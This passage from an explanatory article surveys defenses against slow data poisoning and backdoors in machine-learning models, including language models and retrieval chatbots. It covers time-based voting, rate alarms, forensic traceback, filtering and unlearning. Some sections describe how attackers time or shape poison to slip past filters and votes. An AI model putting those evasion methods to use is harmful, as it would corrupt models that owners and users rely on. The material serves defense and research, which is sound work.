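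That assumption is reasonable for a company that records when its users' reports arrive. It is less safe for the dates on web pages, which each site's owner sets. Wang and Feizi suggest using the date when the data was first collected instead. The data collector also needs to keep the original copy, since an attacker who edits an old page could otherwise put new poison under an old date.

An earlier defense used time in a similar way. In *Casting out Demons*, Cretu, Stavrou and colleagues divided about 500 hours of network traffic into slices of three to five hours and trained a separate detector on each slice. The detectors voted on which traffic was abnormal, and the researchers trained a final detector on the traffic that remained. Cleaning the data this way raised the average detection rate fivefold. The method relied on each attack being brief enough to be absent from most slices.

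Cretu and colleagues recognized that a persistent attack would break this assumption. They proposed that sites exchange models of abnormal traffic, because an attacker would find it hard to blend in with normal traffic at every site at once.

The method can also discard a lot of honest data. In *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, it rejected all the training data for the Android malware detector. It did better on a system that predicts data breaches, reversing 55% of the attacks and leaving the system's overall score at 91% of its original value.

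### Models from different months vote

Wang and Feizi's defense, temporal aggregation, uses a vote to produce the final answer rather than to clean the data. At the end of each period, such as a month, the owner trains a new model on the last *n* periods of data. The latest *k* models then vote on every answer. Because the older models are reused, the owner trains only one model per period, as many owners do anyway.

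This limits an attack because one that began within the last *τ* months can have affected only the latest *τ* models. In the worst case, all of them vote for the same wrong answer. The right answer still wins if it leads that answer by more than *τ* votes among the older models. If it leads by exactly *τ*, the vote is tied and a fixed rule decides.

Suppose 24 models vote, each trained on one month of data. Twenty choose the right label, and the four oldest all choose the same wrong label. The table shows the worst case as the attacker corrupts more of the latest months.

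| Latest months corrupted | Votes for the right label | Votes for the rival | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 4 | Right label |
| 7 | 13 | 11 | Right label |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | Depends on the tie rule |
| 9 | 11 | 13 | Rival |

The answer therefore stays correct when an attacker corrupts the latest eight months if the tie rule favors the right label, or the latest seven if it doesn't. The amount of poison doesn't matter, because the calculation assumes that the attacker fully controls every affected model.

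The result depends on which models disagree. If the four newest models, rather than the four oldest, had voted for the rival, the answer would have survived 12 corrupted months with a favorable tie rule, because the attacker would gain nothing by corrupting models that already voted for the rival.

The guarantee for duration covers an attack at any time, including one that ended long ago. If each model learns from *n* months of data, an attack lasting *τ* months can affect up to *τ* + *n* − 1 models. With *n* = 1, the answer in the example is also safe against attacks of up to eight months. With *n* = 3 and the same votes, it is safe only against attacks of up to six months, because poison from one month can reach three models.

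An owner can calculate these limits for every answer from the votes alone, without knowing whether the data is clean. If the data is already poisoned, the limits show how early an attack must have started, or how long it must have lasted, to have changed that answer.

### How the vote did on news headlines

Wang and Feizi tested the method by predicting which of 41 news categories a HuffPost headline belonged to. Their dataset had 191,939 headlines published over 71 months, from February 2012 to December 2017. They tested on the 91,329 headlines from the last 35 months, predicting each month's categories with models trained only on earlier months.

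For a sizable share of the test headlines, 24 models, each trained on one month of data, together gave a correct answer that was provably safe from attacks that began no more than 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted no more than 6 to 9 months. The duration limits are lower because that guarantee must also cover attacks from further in the past.

That share can't be much more than half, because the classifiers weren't very accurate. A single model trained on the latest month got 54.09% of the headlines right, and voting reduced accuracy slightly. Wang and Feizi assumed the headlines were clean and calculated from the votes how much corruption each answer would survive, without running any attacks.

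Using old models can reduce accuracy, but the effect varied widely between categories. When a single model learned from the latest 12 months instead of only the latest month, its accuracy on world news fell from 59% to 26%, while its accuracy on travel rose from 52% to 62%. The vote also puts honest contributors at a disadvantage when they write about a new subject, because most of the models may never have seen that subject.

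The extra computing was small because all the monthly models shared RoBERTa, an existing language model that turned each headline into a list of 768 numbers. Each month's training added only a simple classifier. But the guarantee doesn't cover RoBERTa. If someone had poisoned RoBERTa's training data, the poisoning would have affected every monthly model.

### A patient attacker can outlast the vote

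The guarantee covers any amount of poison, but only for a limited time. Even if all 24 one-month models agree, an attacker who corrupts the latest 13 wins the vote, so no answer can be guaranteed against more than 12 months of poisoning. Extending this to two years would take 48 models, half of them more than two years old.

The theorem assumes that one poisoned item is enough to take over a model, so it doesn't guarantee protection against someone who adds one item a month for 13 months. A real attacker would usually need more than one item per model. Suppose a backdoor takes 250 poisoned items in a model's training data. If one model were trained on all the data, an attacker could add those 250 over 13 months, at less than one a day. To win a vote among models each trained on one month of data, the attacker would need to add 250 in each of 13 months, or about eight a day.

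Voting can therefore force a slow attacker to speed up, which makes the attack easier for a rate rule to catch. In the mail provider's slice of reports about one bank, eight extra reports a day would be more than one and a half standard deviations, and a suitable CUSUM would typically raise an alarm within ten days.

### Combining limits on rate and time

A rate rule limits only how fast an attacker can add poison, while temporal aggregation limits only how long the attacker can do so. The table compares the provider's fixed limit of 11,000 reports a day with a vote that is safe from attacks lasting up to eight months.

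| Fraudulent reports | Length of attack | Fixed daily limit | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 a day | 1 day | Alarm | Answer survives |
| 400 a day | 50 days | No alarm | Answer survives |
| 2,000 a day | 13 months | Alarm | No guarantee |
| 400 a day | 13 months | No alarm | No guarantee |

Using both the rate rule and the vote leaves only the attack in the last row, which is too slow for the rule to catch and lasts long enough to defeat the vote. To defend against it, the owner would need to know how much poison a monthly model can be trained on before its answer changes.

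Suppose the provider could prove that a monthly model's answer can't change unless its data contains at least 30 fraudulent reports about the bank. An attacker would have to add about one a day for more than eight months. A CUSUM tuned to that rate would very probably raise an alarm in that time. The provider would still have to act on the alarm and remove the poison before the attacker won the vote.

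Current proofs for voting don't give that number. Wang and Feizi note that their method also protects against a limited number of poisoned items, and that an owner could combine limits on number and time. But the proof assumes that one poisoned item can take over a model. If poisoned items arrive in different months over more than eight months, the answer in the 24-model example is therefore guaranteed to survive only eight of them. Wang and Feizi also suggest that delaying an attack would give other detection methods more data, but they didn't test their method in combination with those.

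*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends voting to language models under the same worst-case assumption. The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every word fragment of the answer. In practical tests, this reduced the success rate of backdoor attacks from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. The guarantee depends on the number of poisoned items and doesn't use dates. Every answer requires running many models, which is slow.

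*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) warns that voting methods can require thousands of models and potentially thousands of times as much data as a single classifier. The defense is easier to build if the attacker can change only labels, as with fraudulent votes on existing messages. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes a version that divides the data without using the labels, so an attacker can't influence which model learns from which item, and each false label affects only one model.

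If attackers never stop, the model's owner has to limit their share of the data. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a model that updates with every new item, where each item has the same chance of coming from the attacker. The attacker can watch the model and use what it shows to choose each poisoned item. Bose and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the long-run average damage and use it to choose training settings that make the model less sensitive to individual items. The owner has to balance this protection against accuracy on honest data.

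The method has been demonstrated for estimating averages and for simple linear classifiers, with attackers supplying 1% to 5% of the data in the image tests. It hasn't yet been extended to training whole neural networks. It also takes the attacker's share of the data as given, so to keep that share low, an owner would still need caps on each source and some way to stop one person from opening thousands of accounts.

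## Once an attack is found, how is the poisoned data filtered out?

By the time an owner discovers an attack, the poisoned data has usually entered storage and affected at least one trained model. To recover, the owner estimates when the attack began, stops the model from learning, returns to an earlier model, identifies and removes the suspect items, then retrains and tests the result. A slow attack makes most of these steps harder because its start is harder to date and more honest data arrives during it.

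The owner should copy the current model and data before changing anything, because the cause may not be poisoning. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a proposed procedure for investigating AI failures, lists both poisoning and drift as possible causes, and allows for the possibility that a model did harm without any attack.

### Dating the attack

CUSUM estimates that an attack started the day after its total was last zero, and this estimate is much more accurate for fast attacks than for slow ones. Suppose the mail provider monitors its reports about one bank with a CUSUM that is tuned to the attacker's rate and raises a false alarm every 1,000 days on average. If the total is zero when the attack starts, the continuous model used earlier predicts that the estimated date will be about 2 days late on average for an attacker who adds five reports a day, and about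 38 days late for an attacker who adds one. In the slower attack, roughly a third of the poison injected before the alarm predates the estimated start.

The provider can also use saved models to help date the attack. If a fake bank message gets past today's filter, the provider can run the same message through each older version. The attack must have begun before the provider trained the first version that accepts the message, and perhaps long before. If a backdoor needs 250 items and the attacker adds one a day, it would show no effect for about eight months.

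The owner should therefore choose a date well before the estimated one. Each extra day puts another 10,000 honest reports under suspicion, or 25 if the owner suspects only reports about the bank.

### Pausing and going back

The owner can pause training immediately, without knowing when the attack started. The filter keeps sorting mail and new reports go into storage, but the model doesn't learn from them, so the filter falls behind as spammers change their methods.

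The provider can also return to an earlier model, but it must go back further after a longer attack. If the attack took one day and the provider noticed within a week, the last clean model is about a week old. After an attack of 250 days, the last clean model is more than eight months old, and about 36 weekly models since then were trained on some poisoned data.

Rolling back to a model from partway through the attack may be a reasonable stopgap. A model from the third month of a slow attack may have been trained on too little poison to misbehave, just as 100 documents were too few to plant the gibberish backdoor. The owner can test it for the known failure but not for triggers nobody has found.

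### Selecting by time, source and content

The simplest filter drops everything that arrived during the attack. If the attacker added *N* items over *t* days and *h* honest items a day match the filter, the poison share of the suspect set is

*N* / (*N* + *ht*).

The table applies this to 250 fraudulent reports about the bank, where *h* is 10,000 for the whole stream and 25 for the bank slice.

| How the 250 reports arrived | Honest reports lost by dropping the whole period | Suspects if the provider selects only reports about the bank | Poison among those suspects |
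|---|---|---|---|
| All in one day | 10,000 | 275 | 91% |
| 10 a day for 25 days | 250,000 | 875 | 29% |
| 1 a day for 250 days | 2.5 million | 6,500 | 4% |

After the one-day attack, the provider could delete all 275 suspect reports and lose only 25 honest ones. After the slowest attack, deleting all the suspect reports would remove 6,250 honest ones, everything honest users had said about that bank's mail for eight months. The new spam filter might then send the bank's genuine messages to the spam folder, so the cleanup could produce a result that an attacker might want.

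A person could instead read the suspect reports. At 30 seconds each, 275 reports would take a little over two hours and 6,500 would take about 54 hours. Reading all 2.5 million would take about 21,000 hours, so selecting by topic makes a review possible even when the topic alone can't show which reports are fraudulent.

Filtering by source as well helps more. Suppose the fraudulent reports came from accounts opened shortly before the attack, and such accounts send 2% of honest reports. Selecting by time, topic and account age would leave 125 honest reports and 250 fraudulent ones, so two-thirds of the suspect reports would be fraudulent. If the attacker had bought old accounts, this filter would miss their reports, but the reviewer could start from a few reports already known to be fraudulent and look for other links between the accounts, such as shared internet addresses.

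### Looking inside the model

Some filters ignore arrival times and look at how a trained model represents each item internally. Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that backdoor examples often leave a statistical trace there. Their filter works on one label at a time:

1. Train a model on all the data, including the poison.
2. Record the list of numbers by which the model represents each item with that label, and subtract the average.
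3. Find the direction in which these lists vary most.
4. Remove the items that lie farthest out in that direction, then retrain.

The filter relies on a trigger affecting the model's answer so strongly that items containing it form a distinct group. In tests, the filter removed many, and often all, of the poisoned items. The retrained model's error rate on images with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

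Other backdoors leave no such trace. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019) tested the filter on 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, after specifying which category to search. In most tests, none of the 135 images it flagged was poisoned, although a random selection of that size would have included about 17 poisoned images.

### Poison shaped to pass the filter

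An attacker who expects a filter can design the poison around it. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that each removed the most unusual 5% of items in each class. One measured how far an item was from its class average, and another measured how far it was from its nearest neighbors. By adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data, the attacker still raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% and a movie-review classifier's from 12% to 29%.

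The attacks exploited two weaknesses. A filter that looks for isolated items will miss a tight group of poisoned ones, because they are each other's neighbors. A filter based on a class average is harder to distort with so little poison, but the attacker can calculate how far from the average an item can lie without being removed.

The filters that Koh and colleagues tested stopped older attacks, which made no attempt to avoid detection, in line with earlier results from Paudice and colleagues. The newer attacks had advantages that a real attacker might lack, including knowledge of the clean training data, the test data and the training procedure. The experiments also covered only linear classifiers. A person might still have noticed the poison, because word counts that pass a filter needn't correspond to a readable email.

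Slow injection could make it harder for an attacker to get past the nearest-neighbor filter by grouping poisoned items together. The filter measured the distance from each item to its fifth-closest neighbor, so a poisoned item needs at least five others nearby to pass. If the owner screens each day's data separately, an attacker who adds one item a day has no such group. But honest items also have fewer neighbors in a small batch, so the owner would have to accept more false alarms or loosen the limit.

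### Tracing a failure to its cause

Once the owner has seen the model fail, the failure itself can guide the search. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, start with one input that the model got wrong and look for the training items responsible. Their method repeats two steps:

1. Split the remaining training items into two groups, according to how each item affects the model's internal settings.
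2. Make a copy of the model forget one group, and see how confidently the copy repeats the mistake. If it is at least as confident as the original, that group is innocent and drops out of the search.

The test works because clean data makes the attacker's chosen answer less likely, while poisoned data makes it more likely. In one set of image tests, the original model gave that answer a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group of data raised the probability to about 98%, and unlearning the poisoned group lowered it to about 0.1%. The search ends when the test eliminates no more groups.

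The next table compares this method's precision and recall with those of the filter by Tran and colleagues, where poisoned items are the positive class.

| Backdoor trigger | Traceback: precision / recall | Representation filter: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow square in small pictures | 99.5% / 98.9% | 95.3% / 92.4% |
| Eyeglasses in photos of faces | 99.5% / 97.1% | 43.2% / 67.4% |
| Altered features in malware files | 99.2% / 98.2% | 2.1% / 15.1% |

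The few poisoned items that traceback missed in the eyeglasses test contributed little to the attack. Leaving them out lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 points, compared with 1.02 points for leaving out the same number of randomly chosen poisoned items.

Shan and colleagues also tested poison designed to evade the method. Making the poison look more like clean data weakened the attack much faster than it weakened the search. In one case, the attack's success rate fell from 99.5% to 28.3%, while the search's precision was still 95.9%.

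Traceback doesn't use dates, so spreading poison over 250 days doesn't directly protect it. The volume of data isn't a serious obstacle either, since a search through 2.6 million images took about three and a half hours on one graphics processor. The low share of poison may be a bigger problem. Poison made up 10% of the data in the image backdoor tests, and in the yellow-square test the method wrongly flagged about one honest item in 1,800. At that rate it would flag about 1,400 of the provider's 2.5 million honest reports along with the 250 fraudulent ones, for a precision of about 15%. Keeping only the flagged reports about the bank would leave three or four honest ones if the errors were evenly spread, but probably more, because honest reports about the bank resemble the poison most.

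An attacker could also stage a failure that leads the search to an innocent contributor's data. Shan and colleagues therefore want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it, and *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* advises treating such findings as indicators rather than proof.

Tracing is easier for a chatbot that looks up documents before it answers, because the poisoned text must be among the documents it retrieved. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a system that checks the retrieved texts, removes the poisoned ones and repeats the search until it finds no more poison. The method in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) detected over 90% of the poison on one small model, with a false-alarm rate just above 10%.

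In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own data and send in only the resulting updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for tracing a failure to the participants who caused it. Such methods typically need a record of the updates made during training. Code-completion models have neither stored updates nor retrieved documents to examine, according to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026).

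### Can a model unlearn poison?

Retraining a large model is expensive, so an owner might prefer machine unlearning, which tries to remove the poison's influence from the existing model. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a small language model. They gave each method a complete list of the poisoned items and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. No method consistently matched retraining.

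Results depended on the attack. With 1,250 poisoned images meant to lower the model's overall accuracy, accuracy was 69.6%. Continuing to train on clean data raised it to 86.7%, close to the 89.2% of a retrained model. The same treatment usually failed against poison aimed at particular images. *MUBox* (2025) also found large differences between attacks. Two of the methods it tested preserved the model's general accuracy but left nearly all the false labels in place.

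Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest two reasons, which they checked on simpler models. Poison moves a model further than the same amount of ordinary data does, and in directions that training on clean data doesn't reverse.

A common check on unlearning can miss such failures. It measures whether an outsider can still tell that an item was in the training data, and most of the eight methods did well on it even though traces of the poison remained. So an owner should test whether the bad behavior is gone.

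#### When the owner has found only some of the poison

After a slow attack, the list of poisoned items will probably be incomplete, so a retrained model will still learn from the items the owner missed. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel and colleagues (2024) changed 1% of a training set and found that retraining without 80% of the changed items still didn't remove the harm. One unlearning method removed a simple backdoor when they had identified only 10% of the poison. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) improved on that method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

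*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) explains why these results differ so much. When poisoned items share a pattern, such as a trigger, the model can easily relearn it from a few that remain. Random wrong labels affect little beyond the mislabeled items, but their influence is spread through the model, and trying to remove them with *Potion* did great damage.

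REM adds spare neurons to the model, makes the original part forget the known poison, and then trains on all the data again. This steers the influence of the poison, including poison nobody has identified, into the spare neurons, which REM then deletes. The table gives averages over three kinds of corruption, where the owner has identified between 10% and 100% of 1,000 corrupted images.

| Treatment | Corrupted images classified correctly | Accuracy on clean test images |
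|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 90% |
| Retraining without the known items | 54% | 90% |
| REM | 81% | 91% |

The REM result is the most encouraging reply to Pawelczyk and colleagues, but it comes from small image classifiers and doesn't show that REM would work on a language model. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) also supports their objection, reporting that existing unlearning methods get worse quickly when the owner has identified less than 80% of the poisoned data. *A Survey on Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes attacks on the cleanup itself, in which poison makes quick removal so inaccurate that the owner has to retrain more often.

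The owner has to find enough of the poisoned items that too few remain for the attack to work. If 100 poisoned items are harmless, as in the gibberish experiments, an owner who retrains from scratch has to find 60% of 250, 90% of 1,000 or 98% of 5,000. An attacker can therefore make a backdoor harder to remove by continuing to inject poisoned items after it works.

After retraining, the owner should repeat the input that exposed the attack, run the trusted test set and compare the new model's answers with the last clean model's. If the failure returns, the owner has missed too much poison and should search again, perhaps from an earlier date. Learning can resume once the new model passes, preferably with a cap on each source so that the attacker can't simply start over.

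### What to record beforehand

These methods work well only if the owner kept records before the attack. The records need to include each item's arrival time by the owner's own clock, its source and its label as first received, as well as a list of the items each model learned from. Shan and colleagues add that the records must resist tampering if they are to be used to assign blame, and describe how to ensure this as an open problem.

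At 200 bytes per report, a year of dates, accounts, topics and votes takes the mail provider only about 730 megabytes to store. The messages take far more space, but the provider needs them to select reports by content or retrain the model.

Deleting old data eventually removes the poison, but it also removes evidence of the attack. *Subtract the Corruption* (Mozafari, Wani and colleagues, 2025) offers a partial remedy for a model owner who no longer has the training data. The owner collects a small set of examples with the same kind of corruption, uses them to estimate how the poison changed the model, and subtracts that change. This nearly eliminated backdoors in the paper's tests, but the owner has to know what the poison looked like.

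Saved models should go back further than the longest attack the owner hopes to undo. Keeping one model a week for three months and one a month for the next 21 months would cover two years with 34 models. An archive of only the last 12 weekly models would contain no clean version after the 250-day attack.
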